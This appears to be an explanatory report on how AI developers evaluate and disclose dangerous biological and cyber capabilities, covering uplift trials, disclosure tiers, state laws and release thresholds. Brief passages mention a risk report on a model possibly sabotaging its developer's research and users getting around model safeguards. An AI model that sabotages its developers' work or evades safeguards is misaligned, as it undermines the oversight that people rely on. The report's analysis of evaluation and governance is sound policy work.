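The trial was large enough for its original purpose. If the model had made no difference and 6% of each group had succeeded, 100 people per group would have given about an 85% chance of ruling out a ten-point increase. The result was inconclusive because the measured increase was so close to the ten-point limit. With the same success rates, the upper end of the interval would not fall to ten points until each group had about 7,000 people. Recruiting enough novices to settle the matter is therefore impractical, and the team would probably learn more by studying other steps or longer periods of practice.

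The safeguard result can't support the claim, because the claim concerns what the model can do without refusals. The result also gives little information about skilled attackers, since none took part. The dossier doesn't support any conclusion about trained biologists.

### Complete reports of weak tests

A developer could fill in every line of a dossier for a test that reveals almost nothing. Suppose it gives a model an easy multiple-choice quiz on which all recent models score close to full marks. It could still describe the questions, answer key, prompts and confidence interval perfectly, and earn a high STREAM score. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard measures the quality of reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

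A reporting checklist might make testing worse. Trials with people are slow, and an honest account of one includes dropouts, broken equipment and disagreements between graders. A benchmark is much easier to describe neatly, so if customers or regulators start to compare reporting scores, companies may spend more on benchmarks and less on trials. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage evaluators to game them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, government evaluators have also discussed how flexible report templates should be, given the wide range of evaluations.

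Readers can only recognise a weak test if they know how the developer ran it. Reed and colleagues could show that OpenAI's version of the virology test had hidden an improvement because OpenAI had disclosed the format, but they could not judge Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons because Anthropic had published too little about them. Some items in a dossier are also hard to complete convincingly for a poor test. The developer of an easy quiz would have to name the step of the threat chain that the quiz represents and the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. If every recent model passes the quiz, a pass can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and the dossier entry would show this.

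This reply depends on someone competent reading the dossier and being free to criticise the tests. A reviewer should therefore judge separately whether the report is complete and whether the tests are good enough for the claim. Even then, a complete report does not protect against a company that manipulates the tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. Detecting that requires outsiders who can run their own tests on the model.

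## What can be published and what must be restricted

Publishing a complete dossier would let outsiders check a developer's conclusion, but parts of it could also help the people the threat model describes. A developer may therefore need two versions, a public one and a fuller one for a small group of readers.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An unpublished file can therefore be a hazard, because someone may steal or leak it. A developer has to protect any detailed threat model it writes, even one it never meant to publish.

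Bostrom describes several forms of the hazard. Specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous without any details if the reader has the skill to work them out. Even proof that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. Drawing attention to a particularly effective idea that is already public creates an attention hazard.

What a report draws attention to matters because an attacker has to find a workable way to do harm among many possible ones. Suppose there are 100 routes, only two of which would work for him, and each takes him a month to assess. If he assesses them in random order, he will need about 34 months on average to find a workable one. A report that narrows the list to ten, including both workable routes, cuts this to less than four months, even if it gives no instructions.

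Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that a company is hiding something may conclude that the information is worth finding.

Bostrom listed the ways information can do harm without trying to weigh those harms against the benefits of openness. His categories help a developer spot a hazard but not decide whether to publish. That decision depends partly on how much the report would add to what people already discuss. Another statement that AI might be misused in biology now adds very little, but a ranking of scenarios based on months of expert testing could add a lot, because most attackers could never afford that testing.

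### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biological evaluations into three tiers. Under this precautionary scheme, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard.

| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants' background, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
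| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and similar parties | Fully specified threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, outline of how evaluators enhanced the model\* |
| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private test sets |

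An asterisk means the tier may depend on the results. The tiers are only defaults. For a very large threat, the Forum would keep most of the full threat model private, even from trusted networks.

The experts disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish the methods they used to improve a model's performance, but not enough agreed for these to go in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent or a general principle, such as giving the model tools. This would help readers a little. Failure after 500 hours of effort is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure after two, but the number of hours doesn't show whether the evaluators used them well.

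The Forum's members wrote these tiers for their own disclosures, so they have an interest in where the lines fall. The Forum cites both commercial and safety reasons for keeping training data private. Both can be legitimate, but a reader who sees only that something is missing can't tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

### How NIST's lists compare

The U.S. AI Safety Institute has two lists for chemical and biological risk assessments in its draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1. The first contains information that may be useful to publish:

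- the general framework for creating threat scenarios
- broad categories of threat actor
- the dimensions used to assess actors' capabilities, such as scientific expertise
- the factors used to decide which scenarios matter most
- the general method for estimating risk
- how the developer chose and organised its expert panels

The second contains information that may be better shared with a limited group. It covers detailed threat scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios, newly discovered paths to harm, details of how an actor could acquire a weapon or use it to cause harm, and information about specific pathogens.

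Both organisations would restrict detailed threat models and publish the general approach. They differ more on methods. The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, whereas the institute suggests that developers can disclose how they calculated the sample size, selected participants and stopped the groups from sharing information. It also suggests disclosing which tools the model had and how many times evaluators ran each test. The institute's position seems better, since these details help readers judge a study and would rarely help anyone carry out an attack.

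The institute also advises more openness outside chemistry and biology. Its general guidelines recommend sharing threat profiles with other companies and the public, except for classified or highly sensitive information. For cyber risks, the institute suggests publishing the full assessment where possible, so that defenders and researchers can correct its assumptions. If the full assessment is too sensitive, a developer can still publish its methods, data sources and open questions.

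### Why the full threat model stays restricted

A threat model can be dangerous even if every fact in it is already public. A fully specified one brings together the steps an actor must complete, the step most likely to stop them, the AI model's contribution to that step, and the defences that remain. The developer has, in effect, done an attacker's research and had experts check it. Likelihood estimates add to the danger because they rank the scenarios.

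The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider how separate pieces of information might combine to cause harm. For example, one team may approve publishing a description of the threat actor, another an example task, and a third the name of the best-performing model. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but someone should also review all three together, along with anything the company has already published.

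This caution conflicts with reviews of safety frameworks, such as the one by Stelling and colleagues, that give developers credit for concrete scenarios. Such scenarios can still be fairly general, but a developer that wants a higher score has a reason to add detail. Reviewers could avoid this incentive by giving as much credit for detail that an independent body has confirmed as for published detail, as the STREAM reporting standard does.

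### When the tier depends on the result

When evaluators test several models on a task that represents a difficult step, a report that names the models and describes the task gives an attacker little help if they all fail. But if one succeeds, he can learn from the report which model to use and what to use it for. For this reason, the Forum recommends generally publishing the names of the models tested but withholding a name if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It makes an exception for models that are already public because naming them lets outside security experts help fix the problem, although it may also increase the hazard.

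Withholding only the worrying results can reveal them indirectly. Suppose one in five results is worrying, and a developer redacts the details of 90% of the worrying results and 10% of the others. When readers see a redaction, they can infer a 69% chance that the result behind it was worrying. This matters little if the developer also publishes an overall risk level, since readers then know there is a concern, but it matters more if the redaction shows which of ten steps caused the concern. The developer can avoid this by leaving out the names of all ten steps, preferably deciding to do so before anyone knows the results.

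#### Claims that a capability is absent

According to the Forum, some experts want developers to disclose more in every category when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model really can't do the task, details of the test should be less hazardous. Outsiders also have more need to check such a claim, because the developer may rely on it to release the model with weaker safeguards. The developer has an incentive to err toward finding its model harmless, since it would lose time and money by wrongly finding it dangerous.

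The details of a dangerous task are safe to publish only if the claim that the model can't do it is correct. If the evaluators underestimated the model, they may have described a task that it can do with better tools. Even if they were right, later models may succeed at the same task. There is therefore a stronger case for publishing the evidence behind the claim, such as the number of attempts, the evaluators' effort and the scores that would have changed the conclusion, than for publishing the exact tasks, especially if the model came close to succeeding.

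### A public version of an invented threat model

The invented dossier on Model A concerned novices and the third step of a threat chain. The table shows public wording for three fields of the dossier's threat model and describes in general terms what a restricted version would add.

| Field | Public wording | What a restricted version would add |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person or a small group with no scientific training, who can use the model through an ordinary account for six months | The cases and intelligence behind this profile, and a fuller account of motives and resources |
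| Threat chain | The harm requires several steps. The trial covered one that depends on manual skill, which the developer considers the hardest for this actor. It did not cover access to materials. | The nature and order of all the steps, the estimated chance of success at each, and the evidence that this one is the hardest |
| Result | 6 of 100 novices completed a safe version of this step with internet search, and 15 of 100 did so with the model. The trial does not rule out an increase of ten percentage points or more. | The mistakes participants made, the kinds of help that made a difference, and how the safe version differs from the real step |

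The public can see from this version that the trial may have underestimated the uplift, because the participants had the model for two weeks, while the actor has six months. A statistician can recalculate the confidence interval from the counts, and a critic can object that the actor might have some scientific training.

The developer's conclusion depends on the third step being the hardest, but the public can't check that. Rewording wouldn't help, because the evidence they would need consists of the details that make the threat chain dangerous.

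Vaguer wording would make the public version useless without making it much safer. If the developer wrote only that it had "assessed relevant scenarios and found the risk acceptable", readers could not compare the study participants with the threat actor or see that the result was inconclusive.

### Unchecked claims and irreversible disclosure

People who favour openness point out that outsiders can't check a redacted claim, as Reed and colleagues found with Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons. Companies make mistakes and have a financial interest in reassuring results.

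People who favour restriction reply that a developer can publish withheld information later but can't take it back once it is public. If withholding too much and publishing too much would be about equally harmful, this is a good reason to wait.

Secrecy can also lead to irreversible harm. A developer might wrongly rule out a capability, with no outsider able to see the error, and on that basis publish the model's weights, which it can't recall. The irreversibility of disclosure is therefore a reason to control who reads the evidence and when, but a poor reason to let the developer be the only judge of it.

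#### Independent reviewers

Reviewers with full access can check things the public can't, such as whether the tested step is the hardest. Government reviewers may also know things about threat actors that the developer doesn't. The public learns from the review only if the reviewers publish answers to specific questions, for example "We agree that the tested step is the hardest for this actor." The statement "we reviewed the threat model" isn't informative, because it would be true even if the reviewers had found serious faults.

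Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the document in a year, 20 readers have an 18% chance of at least one leak. The few people with the necessary expertise may also know each other and share the same assumptions. Even so, review by these readers is the only remedy that tests the hidden evidence before release. It works best when the group is small, includes at least one person who did not help choose the threat model, and is free to publish its disagreement.

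#### Reasons for redactions

Publishing the reasons for redactions takes little effort and lets readers distinguish trade secrets from dangers to the public. A reader might accept a developer withholding a dangerous task but object if it withholds the number of study participants as a trade secret. The reasons don't show whether the withheld evidence is sound, though, and a very precise reason can create an attention hazard by revealing which passage is important. Developers can reduce that hazard by explaining redactions for a whole field instead of line by line.

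#### Delayed release

The Forum suggests that developers may share details of a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. Waiting for a fix works well if the developer controls every copy of the model. A preset period is riskier, since the weakness may still exist when it ends, particularly in a model whose weights anyone can download. Details of a threat chain may remain dangerous for decades, because no software update makes them obsolete.

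Delayed publication also prevents outsiders from influencing the original release. Its main value is holding the company to account later, because readers who can compare last year's forecast with what happened can better judge how far to trust this year's.

#### Signed summaries

A signature shows who is responsible for a summary, and a manager who has to sign may read the evidence more carefully. But a signature adds no evidence, and an honest person can sign a mistaken conclusion. Signatures are more useful if the company has to keep the full document, so that an investigator can later compare it with the summary. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An investigator could then check that the company had not rewritten its reasoning after something went wrong.

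### What the law requires in December 2026

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the regulator sees the full report. In California, the public gets a summary, and the company generally keeps the full version.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. They may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

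The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only if and to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

#### California's SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize in the report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all of this in a system card.

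Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

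These rules provide published reasons for redactions and a record for later investigators. They may still miss a lot of withheld information, because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that writes a short summary may have nothing to redact and therefore no omissions to explain. The section also gives outside reviewers no right to read the full assessment.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for reports of critical safety incidents. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the reports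 are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This restricted sharing resembles the Forum's middle tier, but it covers incidents, not the threat model behind a release.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. New York's redaction rules are therefore probably close to California's, although small differences in wording could matter to a developer that wants to withhold information.

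Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. Before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman observed that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers were following their own safety frameworks.

#### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon as one way a model could do so.

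The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must then hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any developer that must be audited, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the preceding year's revenue.

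LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill as it passed both houses, mentions rules on accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. The law also exempts specified information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, so the public won't see everything the state receives.

Akerman describes the auditor's job as determining whether a developer follows its own stated protocols. An auditor could catch a company that promised a trial with novices and never ran it. But if the company's framework requires only an easy multiple-choice test, the company can pass the audit even if no one has measured uplift.

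## How the documents feed thresholds and release decisions

To decide whether to release an AI model, a developer takes a threshold from the threat model, uses the uplift dossier to judge whether the AI model has reached it, and tests the safeguards to estimate the remaining risk. An authorized person or committee then decides whether to release the AI model, add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or cancel it.

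A mistake at an early step carries through to later ones. If the threshold concerns novices but the main danger comes from trained teams, even a flawless trial with novices can lead to a confident but wrong decision. The developer may also have to repeat some steps. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established risk management standards call for a new assessment after each round of added safeguards. Amazon's retest of its model followed this pattern.

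The options suit different findings. Added safeguards mainly help against people who use the model through the developer's service. Restricted access suits a capability that defenders need and that the developer can offer to vetted customers. A delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the time, for example to run another trial or fix vulnerable software. Withholding the model still leaves some risk, because the company's staff and agents may keep using it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the most advanced systems often run inside companies first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use.

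### Capability, uplift and risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes four kinds of threshold. A capability threshold names something the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm. A compute threshold limits the processing power used in training, and an outcome-based threshold describes a scenario in which the model helps someone cause a particular harm. For biology, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which the Forum considers easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

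Most of the biological thresholds are in effect uplift thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Because of that comparison, a developer can't determine whether a model has crossed the threshold by testing the model alone.

The invented dossier on Model A shows how capability thresholds differ from uplift thresholds. The model outscored experts on a troubleshooting benchmark, so it would cross a capability threshold set at expert level. In the trial, it raised novices' success at one step by an estimated 9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 17.4, so the result doesn't establish whether it crosses an uplift threshold of 10 points.

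Suppose a risk threshold is set at 0.01 additional successful attacks a year. If 20 people a year reach this step, and 1% of those who complete it go on to cause the harm, a nine-point increase adds 20 × 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.018 attacks a year, which is over the limit. If only five people a year reach the step, the figure is 0.0045, which is under it. The risk threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but whether it is exceeded depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows.

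A developer can use an easily tested capability threshold to decide when to run a trial, an uplift threshold to decide on safeguards, and a rough risk calculation to check that the uplift threshold is sensible.

The Forum acknowledges that companies have no shared definition of "significant" uplift. In the policies it compared in May 2025, OpenAI measured assistance against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever was publicly available at the time. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. The Forum thinks a fixed year keeps developers from changing the baseline to suit themselves, but may become too rigid as the world changes.

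### The thresholds of three developers

The table gives the thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | None |
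| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people. | High: removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human help. |
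| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | One threshold for uplift in cyberattacks |

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at different companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic promises to keep at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and security measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this promise holds whatever competitors do.

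Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, but its current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's study reported material uplift only in the radiological area, so a similar finding at Anthropic would not fall under either threshold. Anthropic could still report it, because the threats listed in its policy are a minimum.

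#### What critics found in 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The twelve developers described who decides much more clearly than the criteria for deciding. Ten scored at least 50% for their protocols on whether to proceed. But eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and none scored above 10% for measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. Without such standards, a company can declare almost any remaining risk sufficiently low.

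Some policies also became less specific. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with a single definition. For AI research, the company dropped its example of a doubling in pace and referred instead to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company may change its wording because it has learned something, but outsiders can't tell whether it has unless the company explains the change.

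The scores measure the policies against an aspirational standard, and they predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, which has a detailed record of changes. But that version still relies on words such as "significantly", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Ziosi and colleagues also criticize the lack of safety margins. A developer that must act at ten points of uplift should start preparing earlier, because its measurements may be too low and the next model may be much more capable. Anthropic once required a margin based on a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts gains from more efficient training. It replaced that requirement with informal forecasts because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin needed to be.

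### Release decisions since 2025

#### Precaution in biology

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Part of the evidence was a planning trial in which participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original principle as "if-then": if a model exceeded a certain capability, then stricter safeguards would follow. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without confirming that the model had met that condition.

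OpenAI made a similar decision in July. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies released their models with added safeguards, so the downside of an unnecessary precaution was relatively small. Some users would have questions blocked, and the company would lose some money.

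#### When a rule-out becomes subjective

Anthropic applied precaution differently to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its thresholds at the time concerned AI that could automate the company's own research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

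When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it treated the threshold as crossed. With Opus 4.6, it stood by its judgement that the threshold had not been crossed and added an analysis of what might go wrong. The second response is reasonable if the analysis addresses the danger the threshold is meant to guard against, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version calls for arguments that the risk is low and no longer sets out fixed safeguards for each future level of capability.

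The same difficulty affects Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, known as CB-2. In September 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2. Trials with novices can't support the CB-2 judgement, because the policy's test is whether the model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, which may be more than the total number of such specialists. A developer therefore has to rely on smaller studies, difficult technical tasks and expert opinion.

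Anthropic had also revised CB-2 in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the revision a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet, since a model might greatly speed up such a team without replacing a leading specialist. A developer could remove the suspicion that it changed a threshold to suit its results by reporting its conclusion under both wordings for the first few models after a change.

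#### Restricted access in cyber security

Before the general release of its Mythos models, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses in important systems. It based this decision on evidence that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so the decision seems to have depended on the company's own judgement. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the decision an "ad hoc success" for that reason.

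The release of Claude Fable two months later went less smoothly. In informal talks, government officials raised concerns that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them. The dispute was mainly about how well the safeguards worked, and there was no published threshold for how much doubt about them would justify a withdrawal.

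OpenAI did have a cyber threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company expected its coming models to reach High. Eight months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It based this judgment on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

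The possible Critical rating affected development as well as release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber security and restricted access to its full cyber capabilities.

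The threshold may not have been the only cause of the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a separate reason for stronger safeguards, and Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in that attack. OpenAI might have paused after such an incident even without a threshold. Outside evidence about Astra's ability came later, when AISI published its Zero Energy results in December.

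### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A developer can require proof that a model is dangerous before restricting it, or proof that the model is safe enough before releasing it without further safeguards. Suppose the threshold is ten points of uplift. Under the first rule, the developer restricts the model only if the whole confidence interval lies above ten. Under the second, it treats the model as past the threshold unless the whole interval lies below ten.

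Model A's interval extends above and below ten points, so the first rule allows an ordinary release and the second does not. A third rule, based only on the estimate of nine points, would also allow the release, but it would not account for the estimate's uncertainty. The developer has to choose its rule before the trial.

The table shows how often each rule would lead to restrictions if the developer repeated the trial many times. It assumes 100 people per group and a 6% success rate without the model.

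| True uplift | Proof of danger required | Proof of safety required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Almost never | About 15% of trials |
| 9 points | Less than 1% | About 93% |
| 15 points | About 16% | More than 99% |

With a trial of this size, a developer that waits for proof of danger misses a model with 15 points of uplift about five times in six. If it requires proof of safety instead, it almost never misses that model, but it restricts a model with no uplift in about one trial in seven and usually restricts one whose uplift is just below the limit.

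Whether to release or restrict the model depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the developer had no reason before the trial to expect any particular amount of uplift, the result leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true uplift is above ten points. Restricting the model would then do less harm on average if wrongly releasing it would do more than about one and a half times as much harm as wrongly restricting it. For a threat that could kill thousands of people, most estimates of the harms would meet that condition. They might not if the restriction stopped public health researchers from working during an outbreak.

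The rules also affect how a developer designs its trial. If regulators need proof of danger, the developer benefits from a small study, because its wide interval will rarely lie entirely above the limit. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to pay for a larger study. It benefits from weak elicitation under either rule, since participants who use the model badly will show little uplift.

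Critics of the second rule can object that it would require an impractically large trial to settle Model A's case. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer thresholds, and if the rule ends up restricting every model, it will no longer distinguish between them.

This objection is strong if "restricts" means "never releases". But a developer that can't rule out a capability may still show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk low. It can also choose milder measures where the doubt is small and reserve severe ones for stronger evidence. Developers did roughly this with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Relying on safeguards doesn't work for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since users can remove them, so the case for demanding proof of safety is strongest there.

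Under the second rule, the developer of Model A would treat it as past the threshold and assess its safeguards. Because no expert has tried to defeat them, there is too little evidence to support a general release. The developer could give access to vetted users while experts attack the safeguards, then decide again. If the experts find a reliable way to bypass them within hours, a longer delay would be justified. If skilled testers fail after weeks of work, a general release with those safeguards would be easier to justify under a threat model focused on novices. Neither result would support publishing the weights.

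A single test usually doesn't settle a decision, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends judging several kinds of evidence together, though it admits that nobody has established which combination is enough. A developer should state in advance which result would outweigh the others. Otherwise, it could keep adding reassuring tests until the worrying one looked unimportant. For Model A, the trial with people should count for more than a benchmark because the threshold concerns what people can do.

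### When evidence expires

A release decision can become wrong without any change to the model, as users' skills, methods of attack and outside tools improve.

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the latest public account may therefore be about seven months old. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, which suggests that the baseline could change substantially in that time.

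Anthropic publishes an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For some internal models, it must do so within 30 days of determining that they pose significantly greater risks. The policy sets no similar deadline for responding to a new outside tool or a newly published jailbreak, although Anthropic can respond voluntarily.

Anthropic originally reassessed its models every three months but extended the interval to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. In the first year of the three-month schedule, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. One careful round every six months may be more useful than two hurried ones, but only if an important event can prompt a review in between.

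A dossier's expiry date has little effect unless the developer says what happens after that date. The developer could treat an expired rule-out as no rule-out and apply the safeguards for the next threshold until it has new evidence. Customers who depend on the model could reasonably object to a sudden shutdown, so the developer could tighten filters or access first and withdraw the model only if the new evidence is bad.

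### Who decides, and under what pressure

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Stelling and colleagues note that the leaders can decide without the group's participation, but that the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind used to name three councils but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

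The people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. The main argument for considering competitors, given in Anthropic's policy, is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what others do. It promises to delay highly capable models mainly where it has a clear lead or where all its competitors have strong safeguards, though it may pause in other cases.

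The argument has some merit, since one company's pause may do little to reduce total risk. But it also gives every company a reason to continue, and the company making it must judge its competitors' plans from limited information. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust when the argument plays a major part in a decision. This is a useful check on the executives, but it involves no one outside the company's own governance. OpenAI's pause in training shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost, at least when an incident has already drawn public attention.

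Defenders of self-assessment can point out that developers know their models best. The cases of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra are also good evidence that a company can reach a conclusion against its own interests. But these cases don't show how often companies have wrongly ruled out a threshold, because such a mistake would look like an ordinary release to outsiders.

Outside review could find some of those mistakes, but Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger this requirement, although the Trust can request a review of any report. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

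SecureBio wants the U.S. government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the problems found. As an evaluator, SecureBio could gain work from such a rule. The proposal would still address a gap, because developers often define the scope of outside tests and, according to SecureBio, nothing ensures that they act on the findings. Independent evaluators could say whether the evidence supports a rule-out. SecureBio leaves open who should have the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what should happen if the developer disagrees.
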